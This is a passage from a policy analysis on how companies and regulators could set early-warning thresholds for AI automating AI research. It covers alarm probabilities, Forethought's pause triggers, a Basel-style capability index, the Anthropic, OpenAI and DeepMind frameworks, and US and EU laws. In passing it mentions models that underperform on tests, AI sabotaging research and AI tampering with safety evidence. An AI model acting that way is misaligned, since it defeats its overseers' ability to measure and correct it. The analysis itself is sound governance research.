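| Any figures a company reports about itself | The company's interest in the result | Private outside tests, suppliers' records |

The three Epoch AI measures that showed an acceleration all leaned towards programming and mathematics, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index also track each other closely, so each is less useful as a check on the other.

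Evidence from real work is a useful addition to test scores because it fails in different ways. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarise an interview with Cotra, who prefers to measure the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, rather than the share of code it writes. This share could rise because a company had become careless about review, but training towards benchmarks would not raise it directly. If it rose together with test scores, that would justify a larger update than a rise in another coding test. Cotra also suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, which would stop them from choosing a convenient moment.

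### From costs to a threshold

A probability alone doesn't determine whether to act. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act than to wait if no event comes. Let *M* be the cost of a missed alarm, meaning how much worse it is to wait than to act if the event does come. If the event has probability *p*, acting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and waiting carries one of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

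$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a three-month pause would cost $10 billion if it proved unnecessary, while failing to pause before the event would cost $40 billion. The threshold probability is then 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. In the example above, one alarm (37%) justifies the pause, whereas an alarm from one indicator but not another (12%) does not.

People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about the costs, and so about the threshold.

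| Cost of a missed alarm ÷ cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Evidence that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | Two independent alarms, barely |
| 1 | 50% | Two independent alarms |
| 4 | 20% | One alarm |
| 19 | 5% | The starting 10%, before any alarm |

The disagreement can come from how the losses are divided. If the company bears the whole cost of the pause but only a tenth of the damage from a missed alarm, its own threshold is 10/(10 + 4), or 71%, while the threshold for everyone together is still 20%. A company that waits for a second alarm may be calculating correctly for itself, which is a reason not to let it choose the threshold alone.

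Bank regulators face the same choice. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) shows that policymakers who weigh errors differently will set different thresholds on the same imperfect indicator. More data can improve the indicator but can't determine how much a policymaker should worry about false alarms.

*M* includes only the harm that the response would prevent, so the possibility of human extinction doesn't justify every response regardless of probability. A pause that only delays a catastrophe by three months has a much smaller *M* than one that gives a company time to fix the problem. Many disputes about thresholds are therefore partly about whether the proposed action would work.

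### Graded levels

Each response needs its own threshold because each has different costs. Extra tests that cost $10 million and would avoid $490 million of harm are worthwhile once the probability of that harm reaches about 2%, but a pause requires a much higher probability. Graded levels apply this by requiring cheaper measures first and more expensive ones as the probability rises.

Chinese frameworks call the levels yellow and red lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed the yellow line as an early-warning threshold below the red one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous assurance and safety protocols. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the lines to separate green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy models in the green zone routinely, must add safeguards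 and control deployment in the yellow zone, and must suspend development or deployment in the red zone. None of the models the laboratory tested in July 2025 had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

A yellow zone that already contains most models is useful only if it changes what their developers do. Otherwise people get used to the warning. More levels can help, as long as each leads to a different action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs thresholds for risk indicators with thresholds for control indicators, so each step up in a key risk indicator could require a stated improvement in safeguards.

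The level of AI involvement that a threshold counts can also matter more than the measurement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. A threshold of half the work would already have been crossed if it counted work AI collaborated on, but not if it counted only work AI led.

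*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, applies the yellow and red lines to models whose weights anyone can download. It recommends more conservative triggers for tests before release, because a developer can't recall such a model or monitor its use. The rule that weighs missed dangers against false alarms leads to the same conclusion. If missing a danger is as bad as a false alarm when the developer can withdraw the model, but four times as bad when it can't, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%.

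### Forethought's two warning signs

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed a design specifically for research automation. It sets the level of concern at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress here means better algorithms, data and tools, without more compute. A company would pause development if either of two warning signs appeared, unless it already had strong protective measures, such as security against state attackers and outside approval of major decisions.

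One trigger for a pause is the company making three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, with AI plausibly the cause. If the compute needed for a given capability used to halve every year, this means it falls to an eighth in 18 months. The long period reduces the risk that a lucky streak triggers a pause. When AI is very likely the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough.

The low standard for attribution is a strength, because a company that had to prove AI's role before pausing could spend months investigating first. Forethought wants companies to pause, at least temporarily, while they investigate.

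The long period also makes the alarm late if progress speeds up suddenly. Suppose software progress jumps overnight to three times its old pace. After nine months, the previous 18 months contain nine months at the old pace and nine at triple pace, which add up to 36 months of ordinary progress. The alarm therefore goes off nine months after the company reached the level of concern. The six-month version goes off after three months. Measuring only every two months, as Forethought suggests, can delay the alarm further.

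The other sign, a test of AI research tasks, is meant to cover such jumps. In Forethought's example, a model that can't do five of ten such tasks by itself is unlikely to speed up research greatly. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still triple the pace of research, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up itself.

The two signs work well together because they fail for different reasons. A test can miss a model that underperforms or needs better tools, but the company would still notice that it was making faster progress. Using both also produces more false alarms. Public models already do so well on METR's coding tasks that they would probably pass a basic version of the test.

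Forethought allows companies to write harder tests as models get close to passing the existing ones. This reduces false alarms but lets a company keep raising its own threshold. If a model passes the final test and the company still doubts that it is dangerous, the company would pause and let a few employees use the model in a controlled trial. If it then decided to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months. Such trials have become hard to run, so the pause might have to be long.

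### A design borrowed from bank regulation

Both signs apply to one company at a time. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes watching the whole industry, with a system based on the Basel III bank rules. Those rules introduced the countercyclical capital buffer after the 2007–08 financial crisis. Authorities make banks hold extra capital to absorb losses while risks build up, then release the requirement in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. In Mehta's version, safety requirements for AI used inside companies tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows.

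The main measure multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and people it can affect. Mehta's hypothetical research agent has 3 × 10²⁶ operations of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. The result, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is above the illustrative limit of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, which the model would have stayed below if the company had disclosed enough to support the lower estimates.

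The strictest tier also requires 1,000 weighted hours of adversarial testing. The company's model has had 1,680 hours, but they count as only 588 because most of the testers were company staff or had limited access. The company therefore can't give the agent more users or tools, and it can't let the agent write to its production systems until an independent audit.

A Capability Surge Index tracks how fast the main measure has been growing across the most important companies. Two faster signals supplement it: crossings of declared thresholds on dangerous-capability tests, and how fast scores on agent tasks are rising. The regulator must respond publicly to the index but makes the final decision, an arrangement bank regulators call guided discretion. Crossing a threshold on a dangerous-capability test can trigger tighter controls immediately.

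The index is Mehta's equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. Basel III uses the gap as its main guide to when authorities should build up the buffer. This was a sensible choice, because when Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, the gap was the best single predictor of banking crises two to five years ahead.

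Its record as a trigger is much poorer. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Miettinen and Nier (2025) report that about 85 jurisdictions had introduced a framework for the buffer, but only 17 had a buffer above zero when COVID-19 arrived. Credit booms before 2008 had pushed up the trend, so the gap stayed negative for years afterwards. Many policymakers felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative, even though the rules left the decision to them.

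The gap was chosen to predict a different kind of shock from the pandemic, so this tests the whole arrangement more than the indicator. But the arrangement is what Mehta wants to copy. Miettinen and Nier also find that banks suffered large losses in past crises that no credit boom had preceded. And the gap can stop signalling danger before the crisis comes. According to Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, it signalled danger in the Netherlands from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008.

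Mehta's index has a similar weakness. Its autonomy and reach factors are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company gave its agents twice as much freedom in the same year, those factors would stay the same. The moving reference point, which Mehta considers an advantage, could therefore hide the industry-wide surge that the index should detect. A fixed reference point would avoid this.

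Bank regulators have responded by relying less on warning indicators. Miettinen and Nier recommend a standing capital buffer in normal times, which authorities can build slowly at low cost, and the Basel Committee (2024) reports that more jurisdictions are choosing one. European authorities have suggested making the credit gap less prominent, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. The equivalent for AI would be to have strong security and independent review in place before any alarm. If such preparation cut a company's response time from twelve months to six, and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the company could set its alert threshold at about a third of the level of concern instead of a tenth.

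The comparison has limits, as Mehta acknowledges. Nobody can audit capability the way accountants audit a balance sheet, markets don't continually price a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can rescue the system if the safeguards fail. Banks also typically get 12 months' notice of a higher buffer, which would be far too long for AI because it moves faster.

### An event with no past cases

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis could check their indicators against real banking crises, although most individual countries had experienced no more than two. Automated research has never caused a runaway acceleration, so nobody can measure an AI indicator's equivalent of the 80% detection rate in the example.

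The false-alarm rate is easier to study because periods without the event have occurred, but there have been few of them. Even if an indicator had raised no alarms in six half-years without the event, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Uncertainty about the detection rate matters more for interpreting silence than for interpreting an alarm. If the rate rises from 50% to 95%, the probability after one alarm rises from 27% to 41%, while the probability after silence falls tenfold, from 6% to 0.6%. The probability after an alarm depends more on the false-alarm rate. One alarm raises it to 64% if that rate is 5%, but only to 19% if the rate is 39%. More years of data can therefore make alarms easier to interpret, but how much silence should reassure people depends on the detection rate, which they can't observe until it is too late.

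The starting probability of 10% is also a judgement. Expert forecasts can supply a starting probability, and some can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Mogensen and Stockton describe, asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters what AI will do in six months, a year and five years. The panelists' short-term record shows who understands current progress. It is weaker evidence about who can foresee a break in the trend, because a forecaster can do well for years by assuming the trend will continue.

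Analysts can also test indicators against smaller, earlier events. If progress accelerates gradually, a speed-up of 1.5 times should come before one of three times. Coding at Anthropic is already largely automated, so an analyst could check which measurements from 2024 and early 2025 moved before AI began to write most of the company's code. An indicator that did not move beforehand would be a poor choice for later stages. Even one that did might not give warning of the automation of research judgement, which may look quite different.

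Rehearsals test how people respond to a warning, but they can't show whether the indicator would trigger one. In Mehta's exercises, participants would face an attempted theft by an insider, a compromised training system or a surge in capability at several laboratories. Organisers would measure how quickly someone assessed the report and how soon protections were in place. These measurements can replace a guessed response time.

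Some dangers can be monitored without forecasting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes regular checks of whether researchers understand their company's work without AI's help, with corrective action if their understanding falls below a critical level. The company can already measure that understanding directly, but someone still has to decide where to set the critical level.

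### Automatic rules or judgement

An automatic rule may act on the wrong number because there is so little to calibrate it against. The AI researchers interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another researcher pointed out that a more concrete line is also less closely tied to the danger it is supposed to represent. A third worried that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work.

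Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reject a mechanical link between the credit gap and the buffer because judgement can take account of evidence that nobody anticipated. But discretion can also fail, as it did when authorities were free to act without a warning from the gap and most did not. Miettinen and Nier note that under the old approach, officials had to prove that credit was excessive before they could ask banks for more capital, while facing opposition from the industry and politicians. An AI regulator would face similar pressure and have less time and weaker evidence.

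Companies and regulators can make these judgements before an emergency, so that nobody has to argue about probabilities during one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to apply. Similarly, a regulator could agree on the costs, calculate the threshold and list which combinations of readings exceed it. With the earlier figures, one alarm would justify a pause unless an independent indicator had not raised one.

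The response could also be automatic at first and open to judgement later. An alarm would immediately trigger the less burdensome measures, such as extra tests and a report to the regulator. The more burdensome measures would follow by a fixed date unless a named official cancelled them and published the reasons. Officials could still prevent a harmful mistake, but their failure to decide would no longer stop the response.

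## Thresholds in company policies and in law

Company policies and laws leave most of these judgements to the developer, which usually defines the thresholds, takes the measurements and decides whether it has crossed them. The laws in force mainly require the developer to publish how it does this. These laws rely on training compute, revenue and incidents, and hardly at all on measurements of research.

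### Anthropic's first research thresholds

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI development. Such AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate its risks, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels with different safeguards.

A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security, which protects models against attackers other than states, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. That level required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against states. Under the October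 version of the policy, automating an entry-level researcher could also have required more than ASL-3 security.

Anthropic defined the acceleration as two average years' growth in one year. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024 the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from larger training runs, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years at that rate gives 1,225-fold growth, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The factor for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and putting it at 2 instead of 3 would have roughly halved the threshold, to about 550. The definition applied to the world's most capable model, so Anthropic could only have guessed at the effective compute if a competitor had built that model.

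Both levels were hard to measure, but at first Anthropic could rule them out as long as its models failed an easier checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. This no longer worked once models could do such tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold.

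### How the threshold changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve, and called the change a clarification.

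The threshold could refer to a doubling of the rate of progress or of researchers' output, and the first takes much more than the second. If it refers to output, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff had reported in March would already have put the company past the threshold, even allowing for some exaggeration.

Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic would consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that automation dramatically accelerated AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and it must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

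To count as a doubling, the rate of progress has to be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on some index, and progress without AI would now have slowed to 5 because the easy ideas had run out. If the rate rose back to 10 with AI's help, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the company would still be below the threshold of 20.

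Anthropic chose this result deliberately in July. It argued that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas the trend might just continue if AI were only offsetting a slowdown. That makes sense for detecting a runaway loop, but less so for detecting a loss of human oversight, because AI could be doing most of the research by then without any acceleration.

The low standard of proof helps, because a company that may act on an expected doubling with a plausible cause doesn't have to wait for years of data. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on an expectation. But the policy doesn't name the index, data or tests that would settle the question, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify these in advance. It also suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, which amounts to admitting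 that its policy has no alert threshold for research automation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the board. Both have to approve the assessment only when the company's case relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

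### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated the measures the company plans to take regardless of what competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry but can't promise to take alone. The table shows both sets of measures for automated research.

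| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Ambitious security research, and in-house testers who find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters | A strong argument that not even groups with a leading state's support could use the models to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for problems | A strong argument that no employee could do so either, including the chief executive |
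| Misaligned models | Systematic assessments of how its models behave | A strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, allowing for tampering with the evidence by AI |
| Outside scrutiny | Risk reports that at least one independent expert party reviews | Third parties that decide whether each developer's argument is good enough |

Crossing the threshold creates few new obligations. If the public version of a risk report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give at least one reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for a published assessment. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

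Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor, and this commitment ends once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It may still choose to pause in other cases.

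The company's reason is that a developer that paused alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do frontier safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. A footnote in the 2025 policy had already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The argument is strongest for pauses and expensive security. It doesn't explain why a company can't commit alone to naming the measurement it will use, which would barely reduce its lead.

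### Do the lines move as models approach them?

A common criticism of voluntary thresholds is that companies rewrite them just before they would apply. Anthropic's record gives this some support. In October 2024, the company turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently into a checkpoint that required more testing but didn't automatically require stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need ASL-3 protection. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. It said that insiders who might steal a model mattered less because the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users, and the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI itself.

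Each reason is defensible, and thresholds that people set before they understood the danger should change as they learn more. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether an assessment is adequate, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company can hold it to the old wording while disputing the new wording.

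Not all of the changes have made the threshold harder to reach. A threshold that a company can meet on expectation alone is quite sensitive, and Anthropic has declared it met. The consequences of reaching it have weakened more consistently. Reports, reviews and progress on research projects have mostly replaced the 2023 promise to pause training and the 2025 requirement of ASL-4 security.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

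OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each set two levels for research automation. The table compares them with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Company | Lower level | Upper level | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Outside review if the public risk report omits important information |
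| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Stronger security at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A higher recommended level of security at each |

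All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's "Critical" level has the most precise numerical threshold. A company knows when it finished each of its models, so it can tell whether a step that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes four. But the faster pace has to last for several months, and three months at five times the old pace produce 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator. The threshold is also hard to reach, since the square-root rule implies that algorithms improve five times as fast only with 25 times the research labour. At the low end of Forethought's estimates, full automation would only double the speed of software progress. In that case, AI could do all of OpenAI's research without reaching the threshold, and the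 company would have to rely on recognising a superhuman research scientist.

OpenAI's "High" level is much vaguer because it depends on how much an extra engineer would have helped each researcher in 2024, which nobody can now measure. Developers have also misjudged how AI affected work they had just finished. The company's statement that GPT-5.6 was below "High" therefore depends heavily on judgement.

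Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold. The February 2025 version of the policy gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example, but the September version referred only to "historical rates". AI reaches this level only after it has accelerated progress, so the level does not provide early warning on its own. The automation level depends on what AI could do, which evaluators might detect earlier.

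Google DeepMind adds alert thresholds to gain lead time. These are test scores chosen so that a model below them is unlikely to reach the level of concern before the next round of tests. If a model exceeds one, the company prepares a response. Of the three designs, this is the closest to an early-warning system, but its reliability depends on the tests, which hardly cover a model's ability to choose research directions.

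### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets this condition, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In either case, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents.

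The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to an early-warning system. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, mostly based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. They describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimates can be ranges or probabilities, but developers have to explain their assumptions. A regulator could later compare these forecasts with what happened, which would supply some of the track record that AI forecasting lacks. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider, but it doesn't require them to measure the pace of their research.

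California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, succeeded a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by the harm caused. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, neither of which an AI system would directly cause by doubling the speed of research.

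Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The requirement to send these summaries is the duty most relevant to automated research, because it covers models the public can't see. But the developer decides what to assess and can comply without disclosing how fast its research is going.

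New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since taken a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar consensus in other states' bills, which centre on publishing and following safety frameworks.

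Such laws can make a company keep its promises but leave it free to change them. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may also not cover a company's best-known policy. Anthropic notes that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't necessarily enforce Anthropic's research threshold.

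| Instrument | Which developers or models it covers | What the government receives | Use of research metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated models | Risk tiers, forecasts, serious incidents | Only if the developer builds them into its tiers |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | None required |
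| RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar terms | Incidents within 72 hours | None required |

### The bills before Congress

Federal proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report critical incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By early December, there were three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws.

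*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | When the government can intervene | Control over the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | If a model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | None |
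| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, which needs approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or public use, and in an emergency | Limits on growth in capabilities or in inputs, and minimum levels of human oversight |

For automated research, the most important difference is whether testing comes before internal use. A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months without asking for approval under MONITOR. Barnett argues for drawing the line even earlier, before training. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no government could verify that a company had deleted every copy. The drawback is that regulators would have to decide before anyone could test the model.

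The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let a regulator act directly on the pace of progress. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power, combined with the power to require meaningful human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

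A limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure, and the existing ones would make enforcement difficult. Suppose CAISI limited growth to 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the recent rate. One release can add six months of progress, or about 7 points, so a company could break a quarterly limit while staying well within a yearly one. A yearly limit would avoid that, but a company that sped up in January might not exceed it until the summer. A company could also stay under the limit by testing its models badly. Inputs such as compute are easier to audit, but limiting them would not stop better algorithms from raising capabilities.

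*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. The proposal's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A law could grant the power to set growth limits now, but CAISI would need to develop the measurement before it could use that power fairly.

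The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still collecting comments on it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could add to, with fines for violations. Emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At their recent pace, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, so any fixed ability threshold in the bill would probably be obsolete before it took effect.

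Anthropic has circulated its own bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This test is based on harm, like SB 53's, although Anthropic's own policy treats faster research as a danger in itself. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

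### Limits that don't need a capability score

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide.

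California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would restrict frontier AI research without measuring capability. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would begin in April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's compute it may use for frontier AI research, including running AI agents. The second would require a company to wait for a set period after it last changed a model before using that model to automate its research. During that period, the company could still sell access to the model, test it or use it for safety and security. The limits would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

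If the waiting period were three months and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the AI doing the research would have a time horizon a little over half that of the company's newest model. Auditors could check when a company last changed a model much more easily than they could estimate an acceleration factor. The cap on compute would be harder to enforce, because the company decides which work counts as research. It would also restrict companies whether or not AI was speeding up their progress, so its supporters have to justify the restriction without relying on a warning that progress has sped up.

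### What governments can see

The US government had limited access to information about frontier models in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could examine research metrics only if their contracts cover them.

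In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for mandatory, independent audits because companies can limit voluntary access. Companies can also drop voluntary commitments. In 2025, Anthropic committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic ASL-2 standard, but its July 2026 policy contains no such commitment.

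Toner and colleagues found in January that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures for evidence of research automation, and that SB 53 and the EU code did little to change this. Companies have reasons to keep the data secret, and they often don't collect it at all because many of the indicators are hard to measure.

Like Chan and colleagues, they describe confidential reporting to the government as an option, with more general figures released to the public. They considered three indicators especially valuable and feasible to collect immediately: how long a task AI can complete, how fast training methods are improving, and what researchers inside the companies observe. The US government could begin with voluntary partnerships through CAISI. If those failed, it might be able to use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some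 authority over private industry for national defence.

Officials could learn less from mandatory reporting than from informal sharing, even if they received more documents. Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were often willing to share information informally. A legal duty could lead companies to route every disclosure through their lawyers. A fixed list of indicators could also go out of date, as Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint did within about a year and a half. Congress could reduce that problem by giving an agency the power to demand confidential data and revise the list, so that replacing a saturated test wouldn't require a new law.

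## Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI progress at twice the normal pace. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that it had not. The measurements changed much less between the two statements than the statements suggest.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, which ai.rud.is attributes to models having saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests.

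Without those tests, Anthropic had to rely more on trends. METR (2026) had asked for more leading indicators when it reviewed the previous risk report in May. The August report included some, and Anthropic concluded from them that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) also reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

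METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version, but no available measure is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. Anthropic's earlier pace on its version of Epoch's capability index was about 15 points a year, so the two ratios differ by less than half a point a year, which is well within the error of a single model's score. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

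METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is about how long AI time horizons take to double at the recent pace.

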